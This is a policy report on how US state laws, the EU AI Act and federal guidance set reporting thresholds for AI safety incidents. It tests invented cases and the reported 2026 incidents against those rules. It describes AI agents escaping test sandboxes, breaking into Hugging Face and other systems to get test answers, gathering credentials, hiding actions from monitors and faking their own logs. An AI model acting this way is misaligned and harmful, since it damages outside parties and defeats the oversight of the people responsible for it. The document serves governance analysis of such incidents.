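# Setting reporting thresholds for low-probability, high-severity AI safety incidents

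## What a reporting threshold decides

A reporting threshold is the rule that determines what an AI developer must disclose and what it may keep to itself. It matters most for events and test results that come before any harm, because news of deaths or a power grid failure gets out anyway. For example, it determines whether a company must tell anyone when its staff see a system do something that worries them, in a test or in everyday use inside the company. What they saw may mean little, or it may be an early sign of something that could kill a great many people.

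In late 2026, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report a safety incident, as Fischer and Presta report in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that one of its systems broke out of a test environment, and no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws that do require reports. The public knows about this year's breakouts through outside researchers, government testers, the developers themselves and the companies whose systems were breached, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI.

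A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a larger class of models that take huge amounts of data and computing to build and then serve many different applications. A law needs a more precise definition than "most capable", and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). This compute threshold helps determine which models the law covers, but not which observations about those models anyone has to report.

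*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "AI agent" for AI that plans towards a goal, works through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under controlled conditions and usually before release. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that evaluations are inherently limited because testers look for the failures they anticipate, while real use produces others.

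Catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or comparable damage, but sources differ on how much of either is required. The US state laws use death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider far too high a bar for a basic reporting duty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a model is safe, cites a definition that starts at billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. The same paper gives the safety engineer's definition of "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An observation can therefore deserve attention because harm is likely, or because the harm is unlikely but would be enormous, and the second case causes most of the trouble with thresholds.

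### What developers observe

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It happened on a particular date, in a sequence of steps that an investigator can reconstruct. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, alongside events that did cause harm. The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an event without a loss that could have led to one "under different conditions or in a different environment". Taken literally, "could have" includes nearly everything, since almost any software error could hurt someone if enough of the circumstances changed. A workable rule has to limit how far the imagined conditions may differ from the real ones.

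The meaning of "near miss" also depends on which event was avoided. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and two security agencies, centres on the control incident, which it defines as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. Harm to outsiders is not part of that definition. A "control near-miss" is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An agent that escapes its restrictions without hurting anyone has therefore caused a control incident under this guidance, but only a near miss if incidents are defined by harm. In this report, "near miss" always means that the harm did not happen, whether or not the controls held.

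A dangerous capability finding is evidence, usually from a test, that a model can do something that would enable severe harm. The closest industry term is "capabilities of concern", used in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives as examples capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive hacking, and autonomous operation. Such a finding describes a model rather than an event or a near miss, and if true, it remains true over time and applies to every copy of the model. Wei and Heim make the same distinction more generally, between "issues", which are conditions of a system, and "incidents", which are events. The distinction matters in practice because the state laws, by Arnold and Llerena's account, require little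 more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, and the only date available for a capability is the day somebody measured it.

A misalignment observation is an observed case of a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions, for example by deceiving them. It may be an event, such as an agent writing one false entry in a log, or a fact about a model. Arnold and Llerena quote an example of such a fact, the nonprofit evaluator METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Nobody has settled how to get from events to a fact about a model, and Sidhu and colleagues list among their open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

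In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had escaped their sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. The break-in was at once an event that stopped well short of mass harm, evidence of hacking ability, and a case of models doing what their developer had tried to prevent. All three would fall under the term "AI hazard" used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators borrow. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the OECD's definition as any event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". One broad term is convenient for a database, but a reporting rule also has to specify when the reporting deadline starts to run and what the report must contain. Both depend on whether the rule covers an event or a standing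 fact, such as a model's hacking ability.

### Invented test cases

The three cases below are invented. They are deliberately thin, because a developer deciding whether to report usually knows about this much.

In Case A, a developer is testing an agent in an environment that is supposed to be closed. The agent gets out and reaches the computer system of a company that has no part in the test, but does no damage there.

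In Case B, a developer evaluates an unreleased model by having untrained people attempt a weapons-related task, some with the model and some without. Those with the model do better, which suggests that it helps novices, but the margin of error runs from no help at all to a great deal.

In Case C, a developer reviews 200,000 sessions in which its own staff used a model. In three of them, the model hid an action from the systems that monitor it. None of the three actions caused harm.

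Case A is a near miss, and under the federal wording it looks like a control incident too. Case B is a dangerous capability finding. Case C is a misalignment observation. Three hidden actions in 200,000 sessions is one in about 67,000, which would mean 15 a day at a million sessions a day. With a count this small, the underlying rate is uncertain. If the sessions are independent, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly one in 320,000 to one in 23,000, a 14-fold range. The count also leaves out any actions the model hid successfully.

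### Importance, duty, recipient, timing

People who argue about whether a company "should have reported" something are often arguing about different claims, some of which can be true when others are false. One person may mean that the information was important, another that the law required disclosure, and a third that the company told the wrong people or told them late.

Importance comes first, and it depends on what the information would change. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether information is likely to change how the government or the public understands risk. By that standard, Case B is important even though the result may turn out to be noise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A developer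 with an ambiguous weapons result faces a similar dilemma on a smaller scale, but telling a regulator is a much milder step than withdrawing a model.

Information can be important even when no law requires anyone to disclose it. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal obligation under the state laws to report the Hugging Face breach, and GovAI records that California officials later said the breach fell below the state's mandatory threshold. Sometimes it is unclear whether a legal duty exists. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes how a White House task force declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The practices that the federal agencies published about a week later for handling such incidents were voluntary.

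A reporting threshold also decides who receives the report. A regulator, an affected party, other developers, investors and the public have different uses for the same facts. In Case A, the outside company needs to know quickly which of its systems the agent reached and how, so that it can fix the vulnerability. The public has an interest in knowing that the incident happened, but a full technical account might help another intruder get in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows one way to divide the information. Some of the episodes involved government websites, and the company briefed the White House, notified each agency and published a general account that left out the organisations' names.

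The argument for a restricted audience is even stronger in Case B, because details of how a model helps with a weapon would be useful to someone trying to build one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) addresses the related problem of models that developers use internally. It distinguishes the system card, which is published when a model is released, from fuller non-public reports to regulators or trusted evaluators. In Case C, other developers may have the most to gain from a report, because their monitors could have the same blind spot. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of information sharing, which is continuous and runs in many directions, from incident reporting, which goes one way, to an authority, after a defined event. Disclosure to investors falls under a separate body of law, which uses materiality as its standard of importance.

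An otherwise sound disclosure can fail because it comes too late. Fischer and Presta report that when an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports. Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short notice soon after a severe incident is discovered and the details later, which meets most of that objection.

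A phased duty suits Case A well, but Case B less well because it is unclear what counts as discovery there. The clock might start with the first suggestive result, a repeat trial that narrows the margin of error, or the decision to release. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which addresses the special case of a government-led project, usefully proposes setting the threshold for reporting a capability below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Otherwise the report would come too late to inform any decision.

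### Silence and flood

A reporting threshold set too high can keep anyone outside the company from hearing a real warning, while one set too low can let through so many reports that the important one goes unread. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the space between these failures as a "narrow corridor between missed threats and unnecessary alarms".

A developer acting in good faith may still not report an incident, because the rule is too narrow or depends on facts that only an investigation could establish. Suppose a law required a report of Case C only if the concealment showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer could not tell whether it did without studying the three sessions closely, and a regulator would never learn that there was anything to study. Arnold and Llerena object that existing laws presuppose information that a report should produce.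 Loose drafting can also leave incidents unreported. Wei and Heim cite research on US data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data, under which companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the decryption key.

A low threshold could produce a flood of reports. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts of model activity for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million. A second pass, in which its model Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, found four incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, all of which the company already knew about. A rule that made every first-pass flag reportable would have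 generated 2.3 million reports for each real incident. However, a threshold can only catch incidents the developer has found, and an earlier, narrower search of some 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access.

The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI disagree about whether reporting near misses should be mandatory. The Forum wants to limit mandatory reports to precisely defined incidents. It thinks near misses and other precursors, the events that form part of a known or plausible path to an accident, should generally be reported through voluntary channels. It argues that broad definitions would make it harder to find the signals worth acting on. The Forum has an interest in the outcome because its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would have to file the reports, but its argument should be judged on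 its merits. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those that occur during training, evaluation and internal use.

Part of this disagreement comes from assuming a single threshold, with one recipient and one deadline. Bommasani and colleagues argue that thresholds should follow from the goal they serve, and the goals here differ. An office that has to send help within hours cannot work through thousands of minor reports, but one trying to learn how models fail may want them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could supply such reports periodically, anonymised and aggregated. Case A could then call for prompt notice to the company whose system the agent entered, while Case C could go to a regulator as one line in a quarterly table, with a duty to explain any rise in the number.

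## Thresholds in current AI law and guidance

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a reporting threshold for frontier developers, in nearly identical words. The EU's threshold depends on harm that has already happened. The US federal guidance of October 2026 covers more than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. As of early December 2026, the California and EU rules are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

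### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, obliges every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute's definitions, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, give that term four meanings:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
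2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under SB 53, weight theft and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone dies or is injured. That condition entered the bill by amendment, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. It excludes thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, even though a thief who copies a frontier model's weights can run the model anywhere without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the copying.

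The entry on catastrophic risk requires actual harm, but it does not mention injury, since property damage can be enough. Only the deception clause covers events that did no harm, so a near miss without deception does not have to be reported.

Two of the four entries rely on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the headline figures suggest. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, as an analysis by the California State Assembly notes. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

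- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model gave expert help to 50 unconnected poisoners and each killed two people, 100 people would die without any one incident reaching the threshold. The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without a foundation model. This exclusion matters for weapons tests like Case B, where untrained people did better with the model's help, because some of that help may be textbook material.

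### The deception clause

Case C, in which a model hid three actions from its monitors across 200,000 internal sessions, comes closest to meeting the deception clause. The clause covers only deception of the developer and only the developer's own controls, and in Case C the staff and the monitors both belonged to the developer. If the model had hidden the same actions from a customer's monitoring system, the clause would probably not apply.

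The sessions in Case C were ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations does not apply either. The exception exists because researchers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and without it they might have to file a report whenever an experiment succeeded. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes the exception as covering evaluations "designed to elicit deceptive behavior". On that reading, it should not apply if a model deceives its overseers during a test of hacking skill, because such a test is not designed to elicit deception. A developer could reply that its safety tests are designed to elicit bad behaviour of every kind, but the exception's wording favours the narrower reading, since it refers to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior".

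The hardest condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Three harmless sessions might suggest a higher risk without demonstrating one. The statute also does not provide a baseline for measuring the increase. The baseline might be the previous model, the developer's earlier estimate, or a world without the model.

"Materially" is ambiguous too. Suppose a developer had estimated the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and the three sessions lead it to revise that to 1 in 10,000. The risk has risen tenfold, but the absolute increase is only 9 in 100,000. A developer that considers the ratio would report, while one that considers the absolute increase might not. "Material" has a long history of interpretation in US securities law, but SB 53 does not define it. The word also applies to three things here: the deception must show a *materially* increased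 risk, the risk must itself be *material*, and the risk must be that the model will *materially* contribute to the harm.

The developer makes this judgement first, and usually alone. Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, but they cannot see what happens in a company's internal sessions.

### Deadlines and contents

The statute's reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

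The 24-hour rule in SB 53 applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it may not cover a near miss. For example, an escaped agent inside a hospital's network might be able to switch off the ventilators at any moment. If it has not yet injured anyone, the loss of control is not a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour rule does not apply unless the agent's conduct also meets the deception clause. If the rule does not apply, this part of SB 53 does not require the company to warn the hospital, though a responsible company would do so anyway and other laws might require it.

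The start of the 15 days is also hard to determine for deception, because the developer may have to investigate to learn whether the event is reportable. A slow investigation could therefore delay the deadline.

The report has to give only the date, a brief description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Kodama and Chen note that a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident.

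### What SB 53 requires without an incident

The four kinds of incident do not include a dangerous capability finding, so a developer with the result in Case B has no incident to report, however alarming the result. This is surprising because the legislature justified incident reporting partly as a way for the government to respond if threatening capabilities emerge, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full act.

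The law provides other routes for such findings. When a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, though it may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can evaluate the model does not count as a release. If the developer in Case B shelved its model, it would never have to publish the result.

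Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The state could learn of Case C this way, and of Case B if the company's staff were already using the model. However, the developer writes the summary, and the act sets no minimum content for it. A company could describe the three hidden actions in detail or mention only that its monitoring had worked well overall.

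SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company in Case B could therefore stay silent about its result before release, but it would take a legal risk if it announced that the model gave novices no help with weapons.

Employees can disclose more than their employer must report. Kodama and Chen explain that staff responsible for assessing or managing risk are protected from retaliation when they report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. These employees need reasonable cause to believe that their information shows a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but no incident has to have occurred. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the whistleblower chapter its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes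 theft of model weights that damages only property. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter covers, but does not change what the company must report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started with a looser test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and that a negotiated amendment followed in January. In the original version, a safety incident could qualify through "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*. The developer had 72 hours from discovery to report it.

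New York's original phrase resembles California's but lacks the word "materially", so evidence of a small increase in risk might have been enough. California's phrase also applies only to deception, so evidence of higher risk from any other source does not make an event reportable. An escape like Case A, in which an agent under test reached an outside company's computers, would have been more likely to meet New York's original test than it is to meet California's.

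The amendment repealed the original article and adopted California's four kinds of incident, including the deception clause and its exception for evaluations. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the 72-hour deadline, but the period now starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. The governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a determination.

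The reasonable-belief wording makes it harder for a company to postpone a report by never reaching a formal conclusion. In Case C, the developer would have to report once it reasonably believed that the three sessions demonstrated a materially increased risk, even if its investigation was still running. A company could argue that the "or" lets its deadline start with the later of the two events, but that reading would defeat much of the purpose of including reasonable belief.

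Reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The office may consider additional reporting requirements through regulation, so New York might be able to require more information without a new statute. Its annual report, due from 2028, must include any recommended updates to the law. California also has an annual review, which must cover the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers subject to the law, but does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

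Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), in early July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe it as closely modelled on the California and New York laws. It covers the same four kinds of incident and sets a 72-hour deadline that starts only once there is reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which removes the ambiguity in New York's version. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

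Illinois is also the first state to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. The audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risk. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could check whether the company followed its own process. The duty to report an incident is in a different section, which the audit does not have to cover.

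### The EU AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

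The EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable general models, to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Kodama and Chen put the computing threshold for these safety duties at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the US state laws, although the European AI Office can grant a waiver.

The EU rule sets a much lower threshold for harm than California's catastrophic-risk category. If someone used a model's advice to kill five people, the deaths could be a serious incident in the EU, because the Act includes indirect causes. In California, the same deaths would be far too few to meet the catastrophic-risk threshold, and they would count under another category only if they resulted from a loss of control or interference with the model's weights.

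The Code of Practice explains how providers can comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, while Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance by other means. Kodama and Chen list the Code's deadlines for a first report, which depend on the type of harm:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
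| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, or to property or the environment | 15 days |

The shortest deadline is for infrastructure rather than for deaths, presumably because a power failure may still be spreading when the report arrives. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, far more than the short statement the US state laws require.

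Near misses generally fall outside the EU's reporting duty, because the Act's definition requires that an incident *lead to* one of the listed harms. The Code's five-day category creates some doubt, since a cybersecurity breach can be serious before it has harmed anyone. The category could be read to cover Case A, even though the agent did no damage. It could also be read as only setting a deadline for incidents that already meet the Act's definition, so that the breach would also have to cause a listed harm. The second reading is better, because a code that explains how to comply with a law cannot easily enlarge the duty the law creates. Once a serious incident has happened, near misses might still appear in the report on it, which must describe any patterns the company found when monitoring the model after release.

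The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that the EU's incident duty does not yet apply to the unreleased model in Case B, or to the agent in Case A if that was unreleased too. The US state laws don't have this gap, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model.

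### The federal key practices

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is based on control rather than harm. It calls AI "SI", for super intelligence, which *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes as the government's preferred term. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not involve hacking. For example, an agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment or moving physical equipment without permission.

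The guidance has no general exception for evaluations. Whether an event is a control incident depends on whether the agent's action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither its operator nor an attacker directed it. A breakout is not a control incident if testers told the agent to try to break out, but it can be one if they gave the agent an unrelated task and it broke out to finish faster. This distinction is more useful than California's exception because it depends on what the testers told the agent to do, rather than on what they designed the test to reveal. But it leaves out some serious events. When an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident, although they may well be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

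An uninstructed action must also be "significant", which the guidance does not define. Severity can depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. The guidance leaves common severity scores to future work and, until then, advises each organisation to set its own criteria and scores for control incidents and near-misses. Two companies could therefore rate the same escape differently. This could affect whether they notify the government, because notification is one of the ten practices and some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity.

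The agencies have not described the threshold consistently. In a press release about the guidance, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The guidance does not require real-world impacts, and it refers to the operator's controls rather than the user's intent. The difference matters for Case C, where three hidden actions could compromise human oversight, and so meet the guidance's definition, without having any effect outside the company.

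A control near-miss is broader still, because it requires only a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident. An agent that searched its test environment for a way out and found none would probably qualify. A mandatory rule with this wording could produce many reports, but a company can apply the term broadly when organising its own records.

Although the guidance is voluntary, state law could give such federal guidance legal force. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to their own incident-reporting rules if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose the federal alternative would then violate state law if it failed to meet the federal standard. Illinois has a similar provision. To qualify, the October guidance would need reporting standards, including deadlines, that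 match the states' own. It may not meet that condition, because it is voluntary and its severity scores do not yet exist.

### The three cases under each rule

The table shows how each rule applies to the invented cases and gives the wording that decides each answer. New York and Illinois appear together because their definitions are the same.

| Rule | Case A: agent under test enters an outside company's system | Case B: uncertain sign that a model helps novices with a weapons task | Case C: model hides three actions in 200,000 internal sessions |
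|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: incident report | Probably not. There was no "death or bodily injury", and nothing shows that the agent used "deceptive techniques". | No. A capability is not one of the four kinds of incident. | Uncertain. The answer depends on "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". |
| SB 53: summary of internal-use risk | Only if the company treats the test as "internal use" and assesses the risk. | Only if staff are using the model and the company assesses the risk. | Yes, if the sessions form part of "any assessment of catastrophic risk", though the summary may omit them. |
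| SB 53: public report at release | Only if it forms part of the model's risk assessment. | Yes in summary, if a large developer is "deploying" the model and the test was part of its risk assessment. | Only if it forms part of the model's risk assessment. |
| RAISE Act and Illinois act: incident report, from January 2027 | Probably not, for the same reasons as in California. | No, for the same reason as in California. | Uncertain, but a "reasonable belief" that the sessions meet the definition starts the 72 hours. |
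| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: serious incident | Doubtful. It may be a "serious cybersecurity breach", but it has not led to a listed harm. | No. The test result has not led to a listed harm. | No. The hidden actions have not led to a listed harm. |
| Federal key practices (voluntary) | Yes, if the escape was "uninstructed" and "significant". | No. The agent took no "uninstructed actions". | Probably, if hiding the actions was "significant" enough to compromise "human oversight". |

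## How the thresholds handled the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more damaging version of Case A, but California officials said the state's law did not require a report. Over the next three months, the public learned of many more incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each incident has three dates: when it occurred, when the developer detected it, and when the developer notified someone outside the company. A legal deadline usually limits only the time between detection and notification, so it does not cover incidents the developer has not detected.

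### The Hugging Face breach

The first signs of trouble came two months before the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to keep separate began leaving messages for one another on 12 May. On 26 May, one gained unauthorized internet access. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how significant it was. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing.

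On 10 July, agents found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Within two days, they had broken deep into the company's systems in search of test answers. They ran code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and credentials, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Nobody was physically hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

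Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company linked the alert to the intrusion the next day and told both Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. OpenAI took nine days to detect the incident and two more to disclose it. Those two days would have met even New York's 72-hour deadline, but by then Hugging Face had spent at least five days dealing with an unidentified attacker.

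The delay looks much longer if measured from the late-May warning signs. If a law had required developers to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI's report would have been due around 10 June, a month before its agents reached Hugging Face. Someone would have had to write the report and someone senior would probably have had to approve it, which might have brought the problem to the right people's attention. A regulator might still have done nothing with the report, since OpenAI had the same information and carried on. Such a rule would also have to specify whose discovery starts the 15-day period, because in this case one team had seen the behaviour and the people running the response had not understood it.

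OpenAI could have detected the breach sooner. It already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. When it later tested its current monitoring system on the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Notification also continued after 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September, ten weeks after the first disclosure, the company had sent notices about misaligned activity to 100 third parties. Not all of these notices concerned the Hugging Face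 breach.

OpenAI's explanation also changed. In July, it described models that were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. In August, it reported that most of the agents already had the right answer but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the answer alone would not earn them a pass. Some had also stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials for the group. A brief description filed in July could have satisfied the state's rules on content but missed the facts that matter most for judging the risk. This supports Wei and Heim's suggestion of a short first notice with the details later.

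### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

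Without a death, an injury or a catastrophe, only the law's deception clause could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena judged that the models might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their activity. They also thought the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the wording of the exception supports Arnold and Llerena. They thought a materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest part of the clause to show, because the breach was so far removed from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

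Evidence published after the hearing makes the clause harder to dismiss. On 26 August, 16 days after the official spoke, METR published an independent investigation that, according to Mission Local, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to deceiving a developer than getting round its restrictions is. The same day, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities made loss-of-control incidents possible.

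OpenAI could still reasonably argue that the breach did not demonstrate a materially higher risk. In tests after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. An internal test without those protections might therefore be weak evidence of the danger from its public products. But SB 53 does not limit catastrophic risk to public products, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without those protections. On balance, the case for a mandatory report was considerably stronger at the end of August than on the day of the hearing. The law's 15-day reporting period runs from discovery, so new evidence can arguably make an old event reportable.

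Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the independent investigation by METR and its partner Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated the breach or fixed the problem. The warning signs in May and the alert on 19 July both fall outside that period, so the dates on which OpenAI first noticed something wrong come mainly from the company itself. A regulator would need those dates to check whether OpenAI had met a reporting deadline.

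### Reports to the European Commission

OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act for general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. There was more reason to count the breach as a serious incident than Case A, because Hugging Face lost control of private data and credentials, while the company in Case A suffered no damage.

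The reporting duty could also depend on the type of model. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack, and the EU's definition excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. Agents using another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI did not describe that model as pre-release. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report the attack to the EU.

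An earlier incident, from May, became public in September. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

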